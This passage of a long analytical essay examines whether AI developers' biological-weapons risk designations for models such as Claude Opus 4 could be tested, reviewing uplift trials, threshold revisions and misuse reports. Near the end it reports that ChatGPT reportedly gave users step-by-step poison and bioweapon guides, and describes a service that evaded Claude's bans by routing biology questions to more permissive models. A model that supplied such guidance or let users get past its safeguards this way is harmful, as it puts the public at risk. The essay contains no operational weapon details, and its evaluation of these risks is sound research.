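Stein-Perlman complained that developers had cleared models without enough evidence. Critics who rely on premise 4 make nearly the opposite complaint, that no evidence would have led a developer to clear one. Andreessen had the same worry when he asked for a "testable hypothesis", a phrase from the philosophy of science.

### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper proposed a way to separate science from other kinds of thinking in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He wrote that "it must be possible for an empirical scientific system to be refuted by experience". A forecast of rain tomorrow meets this standard because a dry day would contradict it, while a forecast that it will either rain or not rain fails because it fits any weather. Popper thought that the more a statement rules out, the more information it gives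 about the world.

Popper recognized that claims that something exists somewhere fail the standard of falsifiability. One of his later examples was the claim that some Latin formula cures all diseases if pronounced in the right way. A single success would support the claim, but no number of failures could refute it, because an untried formula might still work. "Some way of prompting this model would let a novice build a weapon" has the same form. If a designation means this, the critics are right that nothing could refute it.

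Popper used his criterion to sort statements, and he did not think the irrefutable ones were meaningless or false. He thought people could still argue sensibly about them, for instance by asking whether they solved a problem better than the alternatives did. That matters here because a designation involves at least three claims, which people have to check in different ways.

The boldest claim is "this model gives novices serious uplift". A trial can test it once someone has defined "serious", the task and the kind of novice. For example, "at least ten more novices in every hundred will finish this laboratory procedure if they have the model" could easily turn out false. Strictly speaking, no trial can contradict a statement about probabilities, because the sample might have been unlucky. Popper proposed that scientists agree beforehand to count very improbable results as refutations, and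 they do roughly this when they set a 5 per cent significance threshold. But neither company claimed that its 2025 model gave novices serious uplift.

Their claim was closer to "our evidence does not exclude serious uplift". That claim is about the test results on a particular day, and anyone who has the results can check it. Suppose Opus 4 had scored no better than Sonnet 3.7 on any test and had given the planning groups no more help. Anthropic had already cleared Sonnet 3.7, so it would have struggled to explain why it could not also clear Opus 4. Its claim could therefore have been wrong when Anthropic made it.

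Outsiders can clearly interpret only the benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI, the research group that published Ho and Berg's review. The claim is also easier to defend when a developer tests less. A company that ran no tests could truthfully say that its evidence ruled nothing out, so the statement means little without an account of how thoroughly the company tested.

The last claim, "we should act as if the model gives serious uplift", is a recommendation, so no observation can contradict it. The same is true of the advice to keep medicines away from children. People judge a policy by what it prevents, what burdens it imposes and whether another policy would do better. A critic could therefore accept Anthropic's account of its evidence and still argue that activating ASL-3 was a bad idea.

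Premise 4 is therefore false in principle, because the companies' main factual claim in 2025 could have been wrong. It might still be true in practice if developers never let their tests clear a model.

### Whether the tests ever return a "no"

They do, at least for some models. These are the companies' own answers on help with known weapons.

| Date | Model | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No |
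| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | No |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Treated as yes |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as yes |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Treated as yes |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | No |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated as yes |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as yes |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as yes |

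Haiku 4.5 is the most useful case for testing whether Anthropic designates every model ASL-3. When this small, fast model came out, the ASL-3 safeguards had been running for months and Anthropic could have extended them to it. Instead, the company kept it under ASL-2 because it thought the model's lower general ability reduced the potential for dangerous misuse. Haiku 4.5 scored 76 per cent on the first of the long virology tasks, just under the 80 per cent mark that points to ASL-3.

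But since Opus 4, Anthropic has given a clear "no" only to its weaker models. In its February 2026 Risk Report, a regular public account of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic said it now requires ASL-3 for any model whose general abilities match or exceed those of Opus 4, as measured by automated tests. It saves the expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the result might change the decision. This is a sensible way to spend money, but it makes Opus 4 the yardstick for later models, even though Anthropic never showed that Opus 4 was over the threshold. Anthropic also can't reach a "no" for a new top model through a trial in which novices gain nothing from it, because it doesn't plan to run that trial. Premise 4 fits this practice better than it fits the original decision.

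Anthropic applied this rule to Opus 4.6. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quoted Anthropic as applying ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", which sounds much firmer than its language for Opus 4. Yet Anthropic had not repeated the planning trial or Deloitte's red-teaming with the new model, and filled those rows of its results table with Opus 4's scores. Opus 4.6 itself had scored highly on automated tests, including 91 per cent on the second virology task and above the human baseline on four sets of laboratory questions. The same table lists the planning trial's ASL-3 threshold as 2.8 times and the result as 2.53, so a reader who took the threshold at face value would conclude from the trial that the model did not need ASL-3.

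Anthropic became less definite again over the summer. In June it wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, so it would treat Mythos 5 as though it did. Part of its evidence was that the model could save experts a good deal of time, although the threshold concerns people with basic training. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 in three ways in one document. In the summary, it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Later it grouped the model with others it had "conservatively treated" as having them, and after the test results it concluded that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold. A critic would need to know which of these Anthropic meant before trying to refute the finding.

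OpenAI has a similar problem with the phrase "on the cusp", which it used both when it cleared o3 and when it designated gpt-5-thinking as a precaution. Transformer found the phrase again in OpenAI's description of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If the same phrase can accompany either decision, the public can learn very little from it about where a model stands.

A developer may also discount a reassuring score. Mythos 5 got 77 per cent on the first virology task, below the 80 per cent mark that two earlier Claude models had passed. Anthropic found that its answers were shorter and often left out small steps that the grading scheme gave credit for, so it did not think the model had become less able. Popper accepted a new assumption made to save a theory only if someone could test it separately. Anthropic's explanation meets that condition, because testers could ask the model for fuller answers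 and see whether the score rose. Mythos 5.1 later scored 81 per cent on the same task, though the company doesn't say whether longer answers were the reason.

### The higher threshold

Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. These decisions count against the view that the company always exaggerates.

By June, Anthropic had paired six biologists with experts in using language models and given each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a specialist beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic called this result its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability, but still decided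 that the model fell short, mainly because it was weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious errors.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The company also asked experts to rate how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight that only a world-leading specialist could offer. No expert gave it a 4, the biologists' median rating was 2, and one of the three chemists gave it a 0. According to Anthropic, the model rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak questions, sometimes misreported published findings, and presented guesses as firm figures. A later model could avoid these specific failings, so evidence could overturn the "no".

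However, Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, shortly before Mythos 5 came out, "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses it only if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threshold now covered only one of the ways a model might help. The change may well have mattered for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on a novel weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". Mythos 5 might have crossed a threshold that required only such help.

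Popper was suspicious of people who protect a theory by redefining its terms. The timing does not prove that Anthropic did this, and the company may have been right that scarce expertise is what holds attackers back. But a company that changes a threshold just before testing a model against it should publish the result under both wordings, so that readers can see whether the change affected the result.

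Anthropic said Fable 5 had not crossed CB-2, but it still restricted the model's use in advanced biology because it thought the model might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. A critic therefore can't infer from those safeguards that the company believed the model had crossed CB-2.

Outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they had concerns about how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. It depended heavily on the judgement of a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten. One automated test, in which models and people design RNA sequences, may have understated the model's ability because the human participants had, by the reviewers' estimate, two to ten times as many resources. The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment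 of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a version to test for other risks. Because the reviewers relied on Anthropic's account of its own tests, their agreement provides only limited support for its conclusion.

### No verdict on Opus 4 and no withdrawal

Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, but it gave no date for a decision and did not say which results would be enough to lift the protections.

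Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, was the nearest thing to a follow-up, though it did not settle whether Opus 4's designation was right. It returned to the planning trial and added that people with Claude 4 models had made far fewer critical errors than people with only the internet. It also disclosed a small 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some without. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so the pilot could not show much about the model. The company was helping to pay for a larger laboratory study and expected the results to inform its view of the risk.

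In February 2026, Anthropic still reported "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4". It gave three reasons: it did not know enough about likely attackers, experts disagreed about how much practical laboratory skill matters, and it could test only harmless substitutes for the real tasks. More testing of Opus 4 might have helped with the disagreement about laboratory skill, but not much with the lack of knowledge about attackers.

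Neither company appears to have withdrawn a biology designation, and Anthropic has become less open to withdrawing one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits it to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that can help with known weapons. Anthropic can still leave a weak model such as Haiku 4.5 without these protections, but the policy has no procedure for reconsidering a model it has already designated.

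If critics claim that the decisions were never open to correction, the lack of withdrawals supports them less than it seems to. A company would withdraw a designation only after retesting an old model in a trial big enough to rule the danger out, and it has little reason to pay for that once customers have moved on to a newer model. Even if half of the designations had been mistaken, there might well have been no withdrawals by now. A company can also correct its safeguards without changing the designation, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology blocks.

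The record does support a complaint about follow-through. In May 2025 Anthropic presented the activation as provisional, and a provisional decision needs revisiting. The company returned to the subject several times but never settled the question it had left open.

### Whether later findings vindicate the precaution

By late 2026 Anthropic was treating a series of models as having CB-1 capabilities, and a defender of the 2025 decision might say that the company had been right all along. The CB-1 threshold uses almost the same words as the old CBRN-3 threshold but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

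But Mythos 5 came out a year after Opus 4. Even if the newer model can help a novice make a weapon, the older one might have been too weak to do so. On the virology questions with images, Opus 4 scored below 40 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent. On the first virology task, though, Opus 4 scored 83 per cent, higher than either Mythos model. That could mean that Opus 4 was already very capable, or only that the task no longer distinguishes between strong models.

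Anthropic has mostly treated the later models as over the threshold because it is unsure whether they are, which is also why it designated Opus 4. The later designations therefore can't confirm the Opus 4 one. Confirming it would require evidence that novices using Opus 4, or a model about as good, did much better at real laboratory work than novices without it.

The later findings give some support to Anthropic's stated reason for activating early, which was to have the protections working before it needed them. If any of its 2026 models can help novices, the company had a year of practice with its classifiers by the time that mattered. This would be a good reason to have started early even if Opus 4 was harmless.

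### Making designations easier to test

The obvious remedy is to set the tests and pass marks in advance. Anthropic's first policy did something like this, but the company dropped this approach in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen beforehand could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In its current policy, Anthropic says it still cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

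A single test result can be a poor trigger for ASL-3. If the trigger had been beating the average expert on the virology questions, Sonnet 3.7 would have needed ASL-3, though Anthropic judged that it didn't. If the trigger had been designing DNA that both works and gets past suppliers' screening for all ten of the test's pathogens, Mythos 5.1 would not have needed ASL-3 in September 2026, because it met every criterion for only one pathogen. Anthropic now plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work.

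But this is an argument against keeping the same trigger for years. A developer could still publish the pass marks for each trial before running it and explain any departure from them. This would help readers judge changes like the one to the DNA test. In June a model reached "high concern" if it got past every screening method for at least one pathogen, whereas in September it had to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. There may be a good technical reason for the difference, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic chose the new mark before or after it saw the scores.

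Developers could also set warning levels below the main thresholds. Testers could measure how long a laboratory plan takes with and without the model, or how often an expert has to correct it. Saying that a model had reached one of these levels would be a smaller claim than "this model helps novices make weapons", and a trial could refute it. One level, based on the rice exercise, might require extra safeguards if non-specialist teams with the model matched specialists. With only five or six teams, the result could change by chance from one model to the next, so the developer would need a larger exercise before relying on it. Anthropic suggests that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for AI that automates research, but it has not proposed them for biology. But more levels would mean more announcements, and critics would probably count each one as another alarm.

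A developer could answer premise 4 most directly by publishing the conditions under which it would withdraw a designation. Anthropic could have written in May 2025 that it would take Opus 4 off ASL-3 if an independent laboratory trial ruled out an uplift of 10 percentage points among novices. Such a trial would have needed several hundred people. The company might reasonably have added that it would reconsider if someone found a new way of getting better answers from the model. Sceptics would then have known what to ask for, and after a year they could have asked whether anyone had run the trial.

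None of this helps much if the developer is the only judge of its own evidence. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed Anthropic's new Risk Reports but noted that they still depend largely on self-reporting. External review could change that. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of the February Risk Report about automating AI research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey that had only 16 participants. METR had seen unpublished material and was still free to disagree in public.

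Anthropic's current policy does not guarantee biology the same treatment. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a Risk Report has important redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross both CB-1 and CB-2 without triggering that review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review of any Risk Report. Anthropic plans a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but not on whether its conclusions were right.

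The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 evidence wanted an outside assessor to see all the unpublished data behind a biology finding, question the company and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports as an example. The 2025 designation of Opus 4 depended on the claim that Anthropic's evidence did not rule out serious uplift. An assessor with that kind of access could have checked the claim without waiting to see whether anyone attacked.

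## What laboratory trials have since found

Since the 2025 designations, researchers have run trials to see whether novices do better at biology tasks with an AI model than with the internet alone. The largest hands-on trial began about a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and its participants could use Opus 4. It found no large uplift but could not rule out a modest one.

Earlier studies had given sceptics some support. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two from 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a mild advantage over the internet, too small to be statistically significant. RAND, a research institute, had teams plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between the plans made with and without a model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical review from late 2024, concluded that the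 language models of the time posed no immediate risk, though it called the research immature. The OpenAI and RAND studies used older models, and neither had participants carry out a plan in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit research group in Massachusetts, ran its trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

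The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, producing a harmless virus, and RNA quantification. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions. The main question, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people would complete the "core sequence" of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

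The models available at the start included Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks and Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The trial included two of the models that developers had designated, Opus 4 and GPT-5, though Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent. Participants could switch between models freely, and Claude models accounted for only about a quarter of use. The result therefore applies to the leading models of mid-2025 as a group and can't show how people would have done with Opus 4 alone.

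The models ran without safety classifiers, so nobody can explain the result by saying that the classifiers worked.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
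| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Four people with models completed the core sequence, and five people without them did.

The models came closest to a clear benefit in cell culture. If they had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large in their favour about six times in 100, just outside the usual cut-off of five. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded, against 62.5 per cent of those without, a wider gap that met the cut-off. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups and the researchers were testing several tasks at once. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

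Participants with models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed every step except the final one of molecular cloning.

### How much uplift the trial excludes

A ratio above 1 means that people with models succeeded more often. The 95 per cent interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and for the core sequence it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Models may therefore have cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would have been, or raised it to more than two and a half times that level. The trial did not prove that models made no difference.

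The interval looks much tighter in percentage points, from about 10 points worse with models to 7 points better, because so few people succeeded in either group. If 6.6 per cent of novices finish without a model, an extra 7 points is small in absolute terms but slightly more than doubles the success rate. For cell culture, the interval extends to a gain of 28 points, so the trial did not rule out an uplift of 10 points on that task. A developer that had promised to withdraw a designation once a trial ruled out an uplift of that size would have had to specify the task.

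The researchers expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the group with models to finish the core sequence, and the results clearly rule out a gap that large. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial was weak at detecting smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, here a rise from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

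To get more out of the data, they later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that people with AI would succeed at a typical task 1.4 times as often as people without it. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86 per cent probability that AI helped at all. The combined estimate therefore makes an uplift much above 2.6 times unlikely, but leaves open whether the true figure is nearer to one or two. It deserves less weight than the planned tests because the researchers added it after those tests proved weak. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

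The 2.62 figure is not comparable to 2.8, the higher uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable in its planning trial of Opus 4. Anthropic chose 2.8 for average grades on written plans and never said what it would accept for success rates in a laboratory.

### Why written tests gave a different picture

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a very large uplift from models of much the same generation in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11 per cent of participants used it.

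Despite the large ratio, novices with models may still have got most answers wrong. A commentator's blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts their accuracy at about 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for novices without models. These figures are probably rough, since they give a ratio of only 3.4, lower than the one reported.

The study supports Barak's claim that models offered more than people could find by searching. He was right about questions people answer at a computer, but the Active Site trial only weakly supports his claim for laboratory work.

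One reason for the difference is that a model can do most of a written test itself. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so many participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. Growing a healthy cell culture, however, requires a person to understand the advice, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong.

The two trials also used different scoring. In Anthropic's planning trial, a plan could score well despite a critical failure. In the Active Site trial, a participant who failed one of the three core tasks counted as a failure, even after doing nearly everything else right. When Hong and colleagues gave credit for partial progress, the group with models did better there too. The two trials therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest.

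The internet group in Active Site's laboratory trial also had far longer to catch up, with eight weeks to watch videos, make mistakes and try again, while Anthropic's participants had two days to write a plan. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

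Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40 per cent of those who had them never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more heavily did not do noticeably better at cell culture, so the researchers could not say how much the models would have helped more skilful users.

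### Clumsy novices or bad advice

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, compared participants' conversations with the models to the laboratory notebooks. Many people had taken the trial to show that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot easily pass on, but the comparison pointed to a simpler explanation for some of the failures.

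They looked closely at molecular cloning, which begins with a planning step that people can complete entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having passed that step, but the notebooks showed that many of them had gone on to use the wrong materials, often after the models gave them wrong advice. Only 29 people had entered the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded at the whole task, so the original count suggested that most of the 56 had failed at the bench. As a share of the 29, the success rate was 41 per cent, which is respectable for beginners.

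The 41 per cent figure may be too high, because people who got the planning right may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway.

Their finding supports the critics' case about 2025. If the models gave bad advice on a step that required no manual skill, they were not yet the expert tutors some people feared. But the finding is less reassuring about later models. If novices had failed mainly because they were clumsy, better models might not have helped them much. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes they identified, and they expect that new trials could find more uplift.

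Other scientists at SecureBio doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They rely mainly on their own combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. The Active Site trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, a task expected to be difficult without a mentor. However, most participants failed at molecular cloning and virus production, with or without AI.

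### A larger trial of written plans

The largest planning trial came from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a trial in which 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The biology part had 139 participants, while Anthropic's groups had eight to ten each and RAND used 15 teams in total.

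Some participants wrote plans using a search engine, some used a model that Amazon had not yet released, and some wrote a plan without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues had decided beforehand that an uplift would count as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who started from scratch and for people who revised.

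The model gave no material uplift in biology, where its effect was the weakest of the four fields, but it gave a material uplift for radiological weapons. Amazon added safeguards against this, repeated the tests, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The Amazon trial also shows that a model's apparent expertise is weak evidence of uplift. In 19 per cent of the biology cases and 69 per cent of the chemistry cases, experts judged the model's instructions as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD. Yet the participants' plans did not improve enough to meet the standard in either field.

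This result is awkward for Anthropic, whose much smaller planning trial of Opus 4 had found an uplift of about 2.5 times. Chance or the way Deloitte graded the plans may explain part of that uplift. But Gupta and colleagues do not name their model, which may have been worse at biology than Opus 4. They also set a demanding standard, which a modest improvement could easily have failed to meet. Their result is a reason to repeat Anthropic's trial with more people, but it is not enough to overturn Anthropic's finding.

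### Whether the alarm was false

Critics who say the developers raised a false alarm now have a better argument than the absence of attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI suspected that their models would help novices make biological weapons. But when Active Site gave novices such models with the classifiers switched off, the novices were no more likely to complete the core sequence than people with a search engine.

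Forecasts made before the results came out support this argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 77 specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. On average, they expected 27 per cent of the group with models and 12 per cent of the internet group to complete the core sequence. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors wrote that the result surprised most of them and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The critics can fairly say that many people who took the danger seriously had expected too much of the models.

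The trial does not rule out the danger, however. Its results are consistent with a doubling of the success rate, and the companies' thresholds were too vague to tell whether a doubling would have crossed them. The participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory, while Anthropic's definition allows an attacker up to a year. But Active Site gave them a stocked laboratory and set the tasks as separate exercises, whereas a real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials, then make all the stages work together. The trial may understate the danger because of the shorter time or overstate it because of the easier conditions, and it can't show which difference matters more.

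Anthropic would have had to start such a trial much earlier to learn before the launch whether the safeguards were needed. METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The METR author thinks such a trial should have happened sooner, and blames a shortage of skilled staff more than a lack of money. Developers deserve some of that criticism, because Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023 and $1.9 million is a small sum for companies of this size.

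Anthropic, by contrast, considered the laboratory evidence ambiguous when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It also pointed out that such studies take so long that developers have released more powerful models by the time the studies finish.

"Ambiguous" is a fair description of the evidence on modest uplift, but the trial's findings on large uplift are clearer. They are strong evidence against any fear in 2025 that a chatbot would turn most beginners into competent virologists within a couple of months.

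It is also true that newer models have come out since the trial began. METR counted four new frontier models released while it was running, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the results appeared. There are also signs that newer models are more useful in the laboratory. OpenAI, working with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, reported that GPT-5 had improved the efficiency of a cloning procedure 79-fold. But that tested what the model could contribute to a professional project, so it does not show that a novice would benefit.

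Newer models do not change what Opus 4 could do, however. A trial of mid-2025 models is the right evidence for judging whether the 2025 designations were necessary, however old it was when it appeared. If a developer dismisses every trial as out of date, its designations can never be checked against the best available test. To avoid this, METR's author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each model are reliable. No second hands-on trial of comparable size appears to have followed by early December 2026.

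But the same author thinks developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because good classifiers take months to develop and using them early helps reduce the number of harmless questions they block. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

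Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist with years of training. Such a person could recognise a model's mistakes and would already have the practical skills that Active Site's participants lacked. Testing experienced scientists might reveal a danger that would not show up in a trial of beginners, but it would not settle whether the 2025 designations were needed, because their thresholds concerned people with only basic training.

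## What the absence of attacks can and cannot show

Most people who call the designations a false alarm have in mind the absence of attacks, not laboratory trials. They point out that more than 18 months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, nobody has used a chatbot to start an epidemic. This is premise 2 of the crying-wolf argument, and it counts against the developers only if attacks or serious attempts should have followed by now.

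### The record to December 2026

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to link a completed biological attack to an AI model. Transformer wrote early in the year that none had happened. In September, *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) still treated a demonstrably working AI-enabled bioweapon as something to prevent. Premise 2 is true as far as attacks go.

The evidence on attempted attacks is less clear-cut. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men, accusing them of plotting mass poisonings with ricin, a toxin from castor beans, for a branch of Islamic State. According to Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), the doctor used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them, but his detailed instructions for making ricin came from a handler abroad.

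The ChatGPT detail needs some caution because Indago sells software that drafts intelligence reports, and says the program wrote this report from Indian news stories in 20 minutes and staff changed only the formatting. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, called the plot an early example of someone using AI to seek knowledge for a toxin attack, but relied on Indago for that claim.

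Accounts also differ on how far the doctor got. Indago wrote that he had not yet isolated the toxin. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reported that police thought he had begun making ricin and were testing its purity. Federal investigators filed charges against all three men in May 2026, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026). MedBound Times' *NIA Chargesheets Hyderabad Doctor In Alleged ISIS Bioterror Plot* reported that investigators accuse the doctor of extracting and preparing ricin at home.

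If the allegations are true, this was a serious attempt, and a model played a small part in it. The case is poor evidence of uplift, because a search engine could also have found suppliers and the handler provided the difficult part. Terrorists were trying to make ricin long before chatbots. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, or a little under one a year. None caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally made crude, impure poison.

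Violent groups have taken up chatbots for other purposes. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, counted at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In India, investigators allege that a man accused over a car bombing that killed 11 people had asked YouTube and ChatGPT how to make a rocket, according to The Hitavada's *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for 'terror engineering'*.

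The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes a Cambridge study of former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. One faction used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but the researcher found that its use of AI had stayed conventional.

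The absence of biological attacks slightly supports the critics, because some terrorists use chatbots eagerly and are still building bombs rather than biological weapons. If terrorists had never used chatbots, the absence of attacks would not be evidence of what chatbots can do.

### What developers have reported

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT for help with biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought even high-school biology students could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the users to the authorities, which the law does not require it to do. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*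 (2026) called the answers "detailed, workable", but neither this article nor The Decoder's mentions anyone who had followed them successfully.

Hundreds of people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The total also combines bioweapons with ordinary poisons, and presumably includes novelists and curious teenagers, so it is a poor estimate of how many people meant harm.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. This may have been an internal rating. But if it was the High designation in biology, then OpenAI did withdraw a designation, which further weakens premise 4, that nothing could show a designation wrong.

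Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five users or groups whose work could have supported a biological weapons programme. Anthropic believed that no company had previously published this kind of evidence about its own platform.

In one case, a classifier blocked a request to help write a grant application for research at a military institute. The research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. The request came through a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not operate. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

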